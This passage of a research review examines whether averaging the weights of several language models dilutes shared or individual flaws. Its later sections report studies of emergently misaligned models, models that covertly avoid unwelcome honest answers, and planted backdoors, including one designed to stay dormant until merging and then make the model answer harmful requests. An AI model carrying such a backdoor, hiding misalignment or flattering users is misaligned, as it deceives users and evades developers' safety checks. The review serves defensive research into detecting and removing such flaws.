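If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, the rate at which both are wrong is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance. If both error rates are 20%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while leaving ρ at 0.36 reduces shared errors to 4.2%.

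Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is partly because the cross-family pairs included some less accurate models. At these error rates, a developer therefore gains more by choosing sources with less of a flaw than by choosing more varied sources.

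### Where the resemblance comes from

The most obvious reason models resemble each other is that they train on much of the same text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to large collections of web pages, such as Common Crawl, that many developers use. Spiro found indirect support for this in forecasting errors. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters tended to be too high or too low on the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. That figure is based on only five subject categories, but it is what one would expect if the models had absorbed existing human biases.

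Models that haven't been fine-tuned provide more direct evidence. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, to name a tree, a tool, a flower and so on, in one word. It then compared the probabilities that base models from three developers gave to the most popular answers. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of the 96 categories, compared with 17% by chance. Popular answers were usually not the most common words, so the models had learned something more specific than word frequency.

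Fine-tuning then strengthens these leanings. In Parikh's tests of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with published intermediate versions, the share of answers matching the overall favourite rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after the first stage of fine-tuning. Later stages changed this share little. Some of the rise came from the model learning to answer questions at all.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested the effect of fine-tuning more directly by training a base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the test topics. The model already tended to use one image for four of the five topics, such as a river for time. Adding one training example with that image for each topic raised the share of answers using it to between 48% and 92%. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the model began to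 use an implausible metaphor only after training on five to seven copies of it. A trait the base model already leans towards may therefore need very little fine-tuning data to grow.

Models with a common ancestor are even more alike. Kim and colleagues found that a Llama model with vision and the text-only Llama it was built from gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both failed. A Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87%, although neither company has publicly stated a connection. Buying from different companies evidently doesn't guarantee different models. But models with a common ancestor can also differ. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but V3.2 gave far more unusual answers in Parikh's census.

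Developers also use similar signals to train their models' behaviour. Many rely on reward models, which score answers during training. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how reward models and people rank the same items. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, reward models agreed with each other at 0.55 and with people at only 0.29, so the models share some preferences that people lack.

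Finally, many models, including NVIDIA's, learn from text that other models wrote. This should spread the habits of popular source models, but it is hard to tell how much it contributes to what models have in common. The models in Parikh's census chose "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked to pick any word. OLMo's base model never chose it in 199 attempts, but after the first stage of fine-tuning the model chose it more often than any other word, 14% of the time. The fine-tuning data included records of an artificial random-word tool that returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. This suggests that the model learned the habit from those records, but Parikh didn't remove them and train the model again to check.

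### From errors to dispositions

Error correlations measure whether models tend to get the same test questions wrong, not whether they share values, goals or other traits. If two models each flatter the user on 30% of prompts, they share that trait, but the correlation between them is zero if the prompts on which they do it are unrelated. Low error correlations therefore can't show that source models lack common flaws, and high ones are only a hint that models with so much common history may also share other things.

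Studies of open-ended answers come closer to measuring dispositions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models' answers to the same open question averaged 71% to 82% similarity, as measured by software that compares meanings. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that any two answers to one question resemble each other. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% exceeded the original study's threshold of 0.8 for high similarity. Ordinary pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so answering the same question explains only part of the similarity.

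Parikh's one-word answers avoid this difficulty, because they either match or don't. In the 20 categories for which human data exist, the most popular answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, compared with 36% of people's. For a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time, compared with 31% of people. The human data come from American students around 2004, and a broader group would probably vary more.

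Models differ much more in style than in content. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on a scale where 1 means that answers from two different models are as alike as two answers from the same model, and 0 means that they are no more alike than random pairs of answers. Overall meaning scored 0.905, use of headings 0.242 and the way answers end 0.101. From 2024 to 2026, different models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly, although the overall meaning of their answers became more alike. This suggests that averaging across models should dilute one model's verbal habits but preserve much of the content of their answers.

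### Opinions, preferences and refusals

Models resemble each other more than people do in their broad values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared the default answers of 21 models with surveys in five countries. People varied widely within every country, while the models' answers mostly favored secular values and self-expression, except in Hindi, where some models gave more traditional answers. For its *AI Values Dashboard*, the Center for AI Safety asks models from five companies to choose between prominent people, companies and countries, and Parikh calls the resulting rankings nearly identical.

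In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models from ten providers a choice between two tasks and made them start on the one they picked. Any two models' rankings of ten types of question typically had a correlation of about 0.79. Nearly every model ranked first a type that the researchers had built from what models write when left to themselves, and all 20 ranked giving ethical judgments and product recommendations low. With only ten types, agreement on a few extremes is enough to produce a high correlation. For professional tasks from nine industries, the correlation fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, and a few pairs of models showed no agreement.

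All 20 models also tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, which Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy. This is the clearest case here of models from many developers sharing an unwanted trait in the same direction, so averaging such models should preserve it. However, avoiding an awkward question is different from flattering someone in an answer, so the result is weak evidence about sycophancy in the usual sense.

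Other studies found large differences between developers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models from four companies on more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two reasonable values. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most models diverged on over 70,000. Anthropic's models gave more weight to ethical responsibility, Google's to emotional depth, and OpenAI's and xAI's to efficiency. The results show that models with similar general values can resolve conflicts between those values differently. The researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement, so the figures don't describe everyday use.

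How often a model refuses also seems to depend on its developer. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), a small Llama model refused politically sensitive requests most often, while OLMo 7B and Mixtral 8x7B seldom refused. Size made no difference, and the study attributes the pattern to how much safety training each developer applied. A tendency to refuse too much or too little may therefore be specific to some source models, so that others can dilute it.

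*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the same model ranks outcomes differently depending on its deployment context. Two source models with similar preferences in a plain questionnaire may therefore have different preferences when they work as agents, or the reverse.

None of these studies compares the most dangerous traits, such as hidden goals, backdoors and cheating on tasks, across models from different developers. A backdoor planted in one model should be unique to that model unless other sources descend from it or use the same poisoned data. Cheating could well be shared, because many developers reward models for passing automatic tests, but error correlations can't establish that. A developer would have to measure cheating directly in every source, on the same prompts.

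## Averaging the weights of several models

In practice, developers can average weights only when the source models are fine-tunes of the same base model. These models are also the most likely to share traits, because each starts with the base model's traits.

### Why averaging weights works at all

Averaging fails for unrelated models because a network's internal units have no fixed order. A tiny network that classifies film reviews might have two units, one that responds to praise and one that responds to criticism. A second network, trained separately, may have the same two units in the opposite order. Both networks work equally well, but averaging their weights gives two identical units that respond equally to praise and criticism, so the averaged network can't tell a good review from a bad one. A layer of only ten units has more than three million equivalent orderings, and the layers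 of real models have thousands of units.

Software can try to match up the models' units before averaging, but this helps only a little. *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning* (2025) reports that averaging image classifiers with no common starting point gave a less accurate model as the number of classifiers grew, even after matching.

Fine-tunes of one base model avoid the problem, because every copy starts with its units in the same order and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to rearrange them. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain this in terms of the *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces. Fine-tunes of one base model tend to lie in a single region of low loss, and the loss stays low all along the straight line between them. Song and Zheng also give a bound on what averaging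 two such models can cost. If d is the distance between the two sets of weights, and β limits how sharply the loss can curve, then

loss of the average ≤ average of the two losses + βd²/8

The last term is the furthest the midpoint of a curve with this limit can rise above the straight line between the curve's ends. Halving the distance between two models therefore cuts the largest possible penalty to a quarter. The bound applies to the overall loss, so it can't be used to predict what happens to a particular trait.

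Too much fine-tuning can undo these advantages. In *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned thousands of image classifiers and found that training the source models for longer improved the averaged model at first but eventually made it worse.

### Task vectors and model soups

A *task vector* is the change that fine-tuning made, or the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights. If θ₀ stands for the base weights and τ₁ to τₙ for the task vectors of n fine-tunes, the average of the fine-tunes is

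θ₀ + (τ₁ + … + τₙ)/n

Averaging n fine-tunes of the same base model preserves in full the base weights and any change that all the fine-tunes made in the same direction. A change that only one of them made shrinks to 1/n of its size. This resembles the earlier split of traits into a shared part and individual deviations, but it applies to weights rather than behaviour, and a trait can shrink much more or much less than the weight change that causes it.

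Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) made this kind of averaging popular with *Model soups*. They fine-tuned CLIP, an image model, 72 times with different training settings. A developer would normally keep only the best of the 72 models. That model classified 80.38% of the images in the standard ImageNet test correctly, and the model made by averaging the weights of all 72 did slightly worse, at 79.97%. But on five test sets with less typical images, the averaged model scored 51.45%, compared with 47.83% for the best single model.

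A "greedy" soup also beat the best single model on ImageNet itself, with 81.03% accuracy. To make one, the researchers went through the models from best to worst and kept each only if adding it did not lower the soup's accuracy on a separate set of images. Because this procedure checks only accuracy, it doesn't screen out an unwanted trait that leaves accuracy unchanged.

It is still unclear which fine-tunes combine best. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging helped more when two task vectors pointed in less similar directions. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) reports almost the opposite across all 2,415 pairs of 70 models from the same collection. With a different merging rule, pairs with similar directions improved, while many others got worse.

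Newer methods edit the task vectors before combining them. TIES sets the small entries of each vector to zero, chooses the sign (increase or decrease) with the most support for each weight, and averages only the remaining entries with that sign. DARE deletes a random share of the entries and scales up the rest to keep the expected change the same. TIES could in principle preserve a trait that a plain mean would lose. If one source in ten changes a weight a lot and the others barely change it, the plain mean keeps about a tenth of the change, while TIES can keep all of it. DARE should differ less from the plain mean on average, although it is often combined with the sign matching of TIES.

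### Planted shortcuts

In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) were the first to study closely how averaging affects unwanted traits. They predicted that averaging would preserve what the source models share and erase the rest, and tested this on three kinds of flaw in BERT and GPT-2, two small language models that were already old at the time.

The first test used planted shortcuts. Zaman and colleagues trained BERT models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and inserted meaningless special tokens into some of the reviews. In those reviews, a simple rule about the tokens determined the label, regardless of what the review said. Under one rule, the label depended on which of two tokens came first. Each model learned a different rule and was trained until it followed that rule more than 95% of the time.

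Zaman and colleagues then averaged six of these models. The averaged model used almost none of the six shortcuts, and its accuracy on them was near the 50% expected from guessing. It also classified ordinary reviews slightly better than the individual models did. A single model trained on the combined data of all six dropped only a few of the shortcuts.

A further experiment used two models that shared one shortcut and each had another of their own. The averaged model kept the shared shortcut, with a small drop in accuracy, and lost the other two. The shared shortcut was just as artificial and unwanted as the others, so whether averaging kept a shortcut depended on how common it was among the source models rather than on whether it was bad.

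Zaman and colleagues suggest that models use mostly the same weights for what they share and different weights for what they don't. They measured this overlap in two pairs of models on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.81 and 0.77 for the ordinary task, and 0.69 and 0.68 for the separate shortcuts. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it seems too small to explain why the ability to do the ordinary task survived almost intact while the shortcuts nearly vanished.

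A simpler explanation is that a classifier has to choose one label. Averaging six models shrinks each shortcut's change to the weights to a sixth of its original size. The words of the review may then outweigh the special tokens nearly every time, which would bring the measured accuracy down to chance even if a weak form of the shortcut remained.

### Age and gender bias

The second test used tweets labelled with their authors' age and gender. For one model, Zaman and colleagues chose training data in which men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones, with young and old authors balanced. For the other, they skewed age in the same way and balanced gender. They measured bias with the *demographic parity gap*, which adds up the differences between two groups in how often the model assigns each label. A gap of 0 means that the model assigns each label equally often to both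 groups.

| | Biased model | Averaged weights | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age gap | 0.185 | 0.063 | 0.099 |
| Gender gap | 0.122 | 0.047 | 0.033 |

Averaging reduced the gender and age gaps by more than 60% each and lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. Pooled training reduced the gender gap more than averaging did and the age gap less, and it raised accuracy by about two percentage points.

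The averages in the table are less impressive than they look. Zaman and colleagues took them from two different mixtures, choosing each because the bias in question was low there. The age-biased model had a weight of 30% in the first and 40% in the second. If the gender-biased model had no age gap, a proportional rule would predict an age gap of 0.3 × 0.185, or 0.056, in the first mixture. The actual gap was 0.063, so the average did no better than this. The gender gap did fall below the corresponding prediction of 0.073. Both mixtures combine a gender-biased model with an age-biased one, so a developer whose model has only one of these biases may add some of the other.

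Pooled training worked well here because combining the datasets weakened the bias in the data. If the two datasets are the same size, men wrote 65% of the positive tweets in the pool, down from 80% in the first dataset, so gender became a less useful clue to the label. Pooling did not weaken most of the planted shortcuts, because a rule such as "this token means positive" remains a reliable clue if the other datasets rarely contradict it. Whether pooling the data can replace averaging the weights therefore depends on whether the other sources' data contain counterexamples to the bias or shortcut.

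### Memorised text

In the third test, Zaman and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2 on 3,000 news articles each, 1,000 of which were the same for every copy. Each copy went through its articles ten times, enough to memorise much of the text. The measure of memorisation is roughly the new model's perplexity on the articles divided by the original GPT-2's. *Perplexity* is higher when a model predicts a text less well, so a lower ratio means stronger memorisation.

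| Number of models | Averaged weights, unshared articles | Averaged weights, shared articles | Pooled training, all articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | – |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

The averaged model retained the shared articles almost as well as the individual models did, but it retained less of the unshared ones as the number of models grew. A model trained on the pooled data retained everything fairly well. Splitting the data, training separate models and averaging them would therefore keep private information out of a model better than training on the pooled data, provided that the information appears in only one part.

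However, averaging weakened the models' memory of the unshared articles without erasing it. Fine-tuning on so few articles had made the models worse at predicting new text, so the ratio for a text they had never seen was well above 1. A fairer measure of memory compares the logarithm of a model's perplexity on its training articles with the logarithm on new ones. By this measure, averaging two models kept about 53% of a single model's memory of the unshared articles, averaging three kept 36%, and averaging four kept 27%. These figures are close to a half, a third and a quarter, so the memory that remained was nearly proportional to each model's weight in the average. For the shared articles, the averages kept between 86% and 90%.

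Zaman and colleagues also write that the models remembered shared text better as more of them were averaged, which was true only when the total amount of training data stayed fixed. Adding models then left each one with less text of its own, so the shared articles probably made up more of its training. When every model had the same amount of data, as in the table, memory of the shared articles became very slightly worse.

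### Splitting data on purpose

Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Disperse-Then-Merge*, turned the idea into a training method. They suspected that models trained on large collections of instructions and answers gradually pick up peculiarities of the data that harm their general abilities. They randomly divided 326,154 examples into four parts, fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-7B on each, and averaged the weights of the four copies. On all nine tests, the averaged model scored higher than a single model trained on all the examples. It scored 20.62% compared with 18.50% on school mathematics problems, and 29.13% compared with 25.83% on a test of truthfulness.

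Averaging alone doesn't explain this. Fu and colleagues also averaged models that had each been trained on all the data with different settings, and the result scored only 25.95% on the truthfulness test. The source models would all have learned the same peculiarities, so there was no reason for averaging to remove them. The comparison fits the theory well, but higher test scores are indirect evidence, since Fu and colleagues did not identify particular biases and check that they had gone.

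### Averaging misaligned models

Until recently, it was unclear whether the same pattern holds for more dangerous traits in larger models. In a 2024 paper subtitled "One bad model spoils the bunch", Hammoud and colleagues showed that merging one misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe, according to *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026). More recent work shows that this depends heavily on what the other models are like.

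Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied emergent misalignment using published LoRA add-ons for two base models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each base model had one add-on trained to give bad medical advice and another trained to give risky financial advice. All of these add-ons also made the model broadly misaligned, so it gave harmful answers to general questions. They averaged a misaligned add-on with either the other misaligned one or a harmless one from an unrelated task. They scaled the harmless add-on to the same size as the misaligned one so that its share of the mixture would fairly measure its influence.

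The table shows the percentage of broad misalignment that remained. For two misaligned sources, 100% is the level expected if each contributed in proportion to its share.

| Partner's share | Harmless partner, Qwen | Harmless partner, Llama | Misaligned partner, Qwen | Misaligned partner, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 77% | 89% | 92% |
| 20% | 62% | 45% | 91% | 86% |
| 30% | 37% | 19% | 83% | 88% |
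| 40% | 10% | 5% | 96% | 83% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 95% | 92% |

With a harmless partner, broad misalignment fell much faster than the proportional rule predicts. When the partner made up 40% of the average, the averaged model still contained 60% of the misaligned model's change in weights but showed at most a tenth of its broad misalignment. The behaviour seems to appear only when most of the change is present, which fits the threshold suggested earlier for the medical experiment by Narang and colleagues.

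When a misaligned model was averaged with a misaligned partner, nearly all of the broad misalignment survived, even though one had learned from bad medical advice and the other from bad financial advice. Both kinds of data had produced the same broad trait. A developer who looked only at the training data might mistake this for two separate flaws and expect averaging to dilute both, so deciding whether a trait is specific to one source requires testing the models' behaviour.

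The tendency to give bad medical or financial advice was harder to remove than the broad misalignment. When the harmless partner's share reached 40%, the Qwen model trained on bad medical advice kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Across both base models and both kinds of advice, the narrow flaw survived better by a statistically significant margin in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the broad misalignment did so in none. A developer who tests the averaged model only with general questions could see almost no misalignment and miss a substantial amount of bad medical advice.

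Zhou and Rodolà used a language model to judge which answers were harmful, and its decisions agreed fairly well with those of a second model and one person. They averaged only LoRA adapters, so full fine-tunes might behave differently. Researchers have measured other traits less often. Published tests of how averaging affects sycophancy, for example, are hard to find.

TIES did not protect the unshared trait in these experiments, although in theory it might have. In a separate comparison with a harmless partner at a 10% share, the Qwen medical model kept 85% of its broad misalignment under a plain average, 86% under DARE and 48% under TIES. Removing the small entries without matching signs left 76%, so most of the extra loss under TIES seems to come from the sign matching. TIES also removed more of the narrow medical flaw, so the extra loss was not specific to broad misalignment.

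### Traits that only the combination has

Pooled training can also produce abilities that averaging can't. Zhou and Rodolà studied *activation oracles*, models that learn to answer questions about another model's activations. One oracle was trained on classifying activations, another on questions about system prompts, and a third on both tasks. None was trained to uncover a secret word that another model was hiding, but the third did so in 23.7% of attempts. Neither of the others exceeded 9.5%, and no average or other merge of those two exceeded 12.6%.

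Part of the reason is that a weighted average of two models can only combine scaled copies of their task vectors. Zhou and Rodolà looked for the combination of the two vectors closest to the jointly trained model's vector, and it accounted for only 37% of that vector's squared length. The rest came from training on both tasks at once, and the ability to find secret words gradually returned as they added it back.

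Finding secret words is a useful ability, but a harmful trait could also arise only from a combination of data, and averaging separate models would then be safer than pooled training. Averaging can still introduce new flaws. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* reports that in tests of sixteen models with up to 70 billion parameters, merging models to suit different human preferences could produce degenerate text even when overall performance appeared to improve.

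### Merging with an earlier version

A developer can also average a model with one of its own earlier versions. This requires no other fine-tuned models, and it weakens the changes made between the two versions. The effect on safety depends on which earlier version the developer uses.

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged chat models with their base models to reduce overconfidence, an unwanted trait that chat models acquire during fine-tuning. On difficult science questions, fine-tuning raised the tested models' average confidence from around 40% to over 90% without a matching gain in accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, a mixture with 70% of the weight on the chat model answered 33.0% of these questions correctly, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the chat model. The mixture's typical gap between confidence and accuracy was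 6.5 percentage points, down from 32.

The mixtures also lost some of the chat models' safety training. Toxicity increased as the weight on the base model grew, although no mixture was less safe than the base model. Both results occur because averaging with the base model shrinks the entire task vector, which contains both the overconfidence and the safety training.

The results are better when the earlier version is itself a safe chat model. Fine-tuning often damages a model's safety, and *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces the damage while improving performance on the new task. *BYOL* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained on Chichewa and Māori. Merging them with the chat version of Google's Gemma 3 brought their social bias and toxicity scores close to Gemma's,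 while the unmerged models had the worst scores. Chichewa test scores rose with the new model's share of the mixture, peaking at 70%, while performance in English declined.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

An equally weighted average can still strongly favour one source model. Choudhary and colleagues made two safety fine-tunes of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. One learned to rate how harmful a medical request is from 0 to 3, and the other learned to refuse harmful requests. A developer might reasonably expect an average of the two to do some of each.

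| Model | Correct harm ratings | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to rate harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |

The plain average refused almost as often as the model trained to refuse, but lost most of the ability to rate harm. It scored 12.7%, below the 25% that random ratings would achieve, probably because it often gave no rating at all. TIES removed that ability almost completely. Each skill came from only one source, so by the usual rule both should have faded.

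Choudhary and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the task vectors. The refusal model had trained on about 262,000 examples and the rating model on about 9,000, and the refusal vector was four to five times as long in every layer. The two vectors were almost at right angles, so the fine-tunes were not pulling the weights in opposite directions. The average of two such vectors has a cosine similarity of about 0.98 to the longer one and 0.22 to the shorter, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. *The Mean is the Mirage* (2026) makes the same point about medical imaging models, where the source with the larger weights can dominate a plain average.

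But a plain average halves both vectors, whatever their sizes, so size alone can't explain why one skill survived and the other didn't. Refusal probably survived because the refusal model had changed far more than it needed to, so half of its change was still enough. To test the role of size, Choudhary and colleagues trained the refusal model again on only 9,000 examples. It then refused 77.0% of harmful requests on its own, and the averaged model refused 58.8%, a larger proportional loss than before. But the averaged model's harm ratings did not recover and were correct only 10.5% of the time. The rating skill may be lost at half strength whatever model it is averaged with. Averaging the rating model with the unchanged base model would test this directly.

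The experiments with misaligned models also show that a source's share of the average can poorly predict its influence. When Zhou and Rodolà left the sources at their natural sizes, one well-aligned model trained to work with retrieved text removed both the broad and the narrow misalignment at a share of only 10%. A badly behaved source could presumably dominate an average in the same way.

Averaging therefore erases unshared traits most reliably when the behaviour disappears once its change in the weights shrinks somewhat, as broad misalignment does. Memorised text has no such threshold and fades only in proportion to the shrinkage. Even a behaviour with a threshold is erased only if the other sources lack it and the source that has it did not change much more than they did. If ten fine-tunes have task vectors at right angles to each other, and one vector is 4.5 times as long as each of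 the others, that one source supplies 69% of the squared length of the averaged change. Developers can measure these lengths before merging and scale the vectors to match, although the second refusal experiment suggests that a more balanced average may still lose a skill they wanted to keep.

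## Whether averaging weights removes a planted backdoor

A planted backdoor is a good test of how averaging affects an idiosyncratic trait, because the researchers who planted it know the trigger and can measure how much of the backdoor survives. They usually measure the *attack success rate*, which is how often the model does what the attacker wanted when the input contains the trigger.

### Merging as a cleaning method

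*Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to propose cleaning a backdoored model by merging it with others. The method is attractive because it requires neither the training data nor any knowledge of the trigger. In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned copies of BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Five of the copies each learned a different backdoor from training data with 20% of the examples poisoned. Every backdoor made the model classify reviews containing its trigger as negative, but the triggers ranged from a few rare words to an unusual sentence structure.

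The table shows the attack success rate for each trigger.

| Trigger | Backdoored model | Averaged with one clean model | All five backdoored models averaged | All five and one clean model averaged | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
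| Replaced synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words linked to a label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

Even the clean model has a success rate above zero, because it sometimes mistakes a positive review for a negative one, especially when inserting the trigger involves rewriting much of the review. A fairer measure is therefore how far a model's rate exceeds the clean model's. Averaging with one clean model left between 28% and 58% of this excess, roughly the half expected under a proportional rule. Averaging all six models left at most 15%, slightly less than the expected sixth. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93% throughout.

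Averaging five backdoored models worked better than averaging one of them with a clean model. This makes sense if the result depends on how many sources lack a particular backdoor, whatever other flaws they have. All five models had learned to give the same wrong answer, but each in response to a different trigger. If all five had learned the same trigger, averaging them should not have helped.

The method also worked on a language model from a public backdoor-detection competition. The trigger made the model produce a specified harmful text 98.5% of the time, and averaging the model's weights with those of one clean model reduced this rate to 2.0%. The drop may be steeper than for the film reviews because the language model has to produce a whole string of text correctly, while a classifier only has to choose between two labels.

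Averaging was less effective when the backdoored model had trained for longer than its partner. When the backdoored model trained for nine passes through the data and the clean one for three, the backdoor's success rate after averaging was still 67.3%. This fits the earlier finding that a source whose weights changed more can dominate an equally weighted average.

### Backdoor vectors

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, explain these results with the same arithmetic as task vectors. They define a *backdoor vector* as the weights of a backdoored fine-tune minus the weights of a clean fine-tune for the same task. Suppose that k of n source models contain the same backdoor vector b. Their average is then

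θ₀ + (mean of the clean task vectors) + (k/n) · b

where θ₀ again stands for the base weights. Like any other change in the weights, the backdoor shrinks in proportion to the share of sources that contain it, while one already present in θ₀ doesn't shrink at all.

Pawlak and colleagues averaged one backdoored CLIP image classifier with nine clean ones for the same task. A simple backdoor then worked on only 0.2% of triggered images in one dataset and 0.3% in another, far less than the backdoored model's one-tenth share of the average. In a separate test, they added a backdoor vector to a clean model at increasing strength, and the backdoor's success rate rose sharply while accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same. So this backdoor, like broad misalignment, seems to need most of its weight change before it has much effect.

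Averaging cost nothing in accuracy here, because all ten models shared the skill.

Backdoors in different sources can also be similar without being identical. Suppose that k of the n sources have backdoor vectors of equal length, and any two of these have cosine similarity c. Measured along the direction of one of them, the average keeps a fraction

(1 + (k − 1)c) / n

of that vector's original strength. With five backdoored sources out of ten, this is 10% if the vectors are at right angles (c = 0), 26% if c is 0.4, and 50% if they are identical (c = 1). Unrelated backdoors therefore don't reinforce each other, which would explain why the five film-review models could clean one another.

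For simple backdoors, Pawlak and colleagues measured similarities of 0.39 to 0.47 between backdoor vectors. Some of that similarity may be a side effect of the subtraction, because two backdoor vectors calculated from the same fine-tune share its random changes. Adding a second backdoor vector to a model that already contained one gave more direct evidence, because it made the first backdoor more successful. The effect was strong when the two backdoors were closely related and weaker when they aimed at different wrong answers or came from different tasks.

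All of this concerns diluting the weights rather than the training data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean examples to the training data can strengthen a backdoor.

### Success by number of models

*Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-Alignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the longest available series of measurements. They averaged one backdoored language model with between one and six others. The trigger was supposed to make the merged model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Arora and colleagues report a shorter series for their rare-word backdoor, using clean partners trained on film, restaurant and product reviews from other websites. In that series, the figures for two and three models are averages over the possible choices of partner.

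| Models averaged | Weight of each | Chen and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 91.7% | 87.4% |
| 3 | 33% | 87.5% | 40.6% |
| 4 | 25% | 16.7% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 20% | 4.2% | – |
| 6 | 17% | 0% | – |
| 7 | 14% | 0% | – |

Both backdoors kept most of their success at half weight but had lost most of it at quarter weight. Success did not fall in proportion to weight, and the pattern fits a threshold. The threshold probably varies with the choice of partner models, because the rare-word backdoor's success with two clean partners ranged from 22.3% to 53.8% depending on which partners were used.

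The series from Chen and colleagues needs some caution. They designed its backdoor to stay inactive in the source and appear only after merging, which is unusual. They tested 120 harmful requests, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which could still matter to an attacker who can try many times.

Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to the smaller weight of each model in a larger average. If so, the other models did not have to oppose the backdoor specifically. An experiment by Zhou and Rodolà on broad misalignment supports this. They mixed the Qwen model trained on bad medical advice with a random add-on of matching size. The add-on can't have encoded better behaviour, yet only 38% of the model's broad misalignment remained.

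But a smaller weight also weakens skills the developer wants to keep. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, averaged six versions of CLIP, each fine-tuned for a different task, such as recognising cars or handwritten digits. Two of them, both for classifying satellite or aerial images, had backdoors. After averaging, these backdoors still worked on 86% and 100% of triggered images, compared with 98% and 100% before, while mean accuracy across the six tasks fell from 89% to 71%.

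One likely reason is that the other four models had not learned to classify satellite images. Averaging therefore weakened the backdoor and the ability to classify those images correctly by similar amounts. When Yang and colleagues added a clean model for each of the two affected tasks, the mean attack success rate across tasks fell from 54% to 29.5%, not far above the 25% for entirely clean models.

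This can't be the whole explanation, because Pawlak and colleagues also mixed models for six different tasks, and their simple backdoor worked on at most 2% of triggered images. The triggers used by Yang and colleagues already fooled clean models on 42% and 24% of images in the two satellite tasks. Part of the weakness therefore existed without a planted backdoor, and averaging would probably preserve it.

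The result also depends on the merging method. On film reviews, TIES removed backdoors about as well as plain averaging. But in the mixture of six tasks, it left one of the two backdoors working on 99% of triggered images, compared with 86% under plain averaging. This is the risk described earlier, that TIES can keep a change made by only one source.

Yang and colleagues also found that backdoors can affect tasks whose own source model was clean. The clean house-number model gave the attacker's answer on 36% of triggered images. The average with two backdoored models did so on 73%, and an average with four did so on 89%. Some of the first increase may reflect a less capable model, because accuracy on house numbers fell from 96% to 66%. But accuracy was slightly higher with four backdoored models than with two, so the second increase suggests that the backdoors reinforced each other.

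### Accidental and adversarial traits

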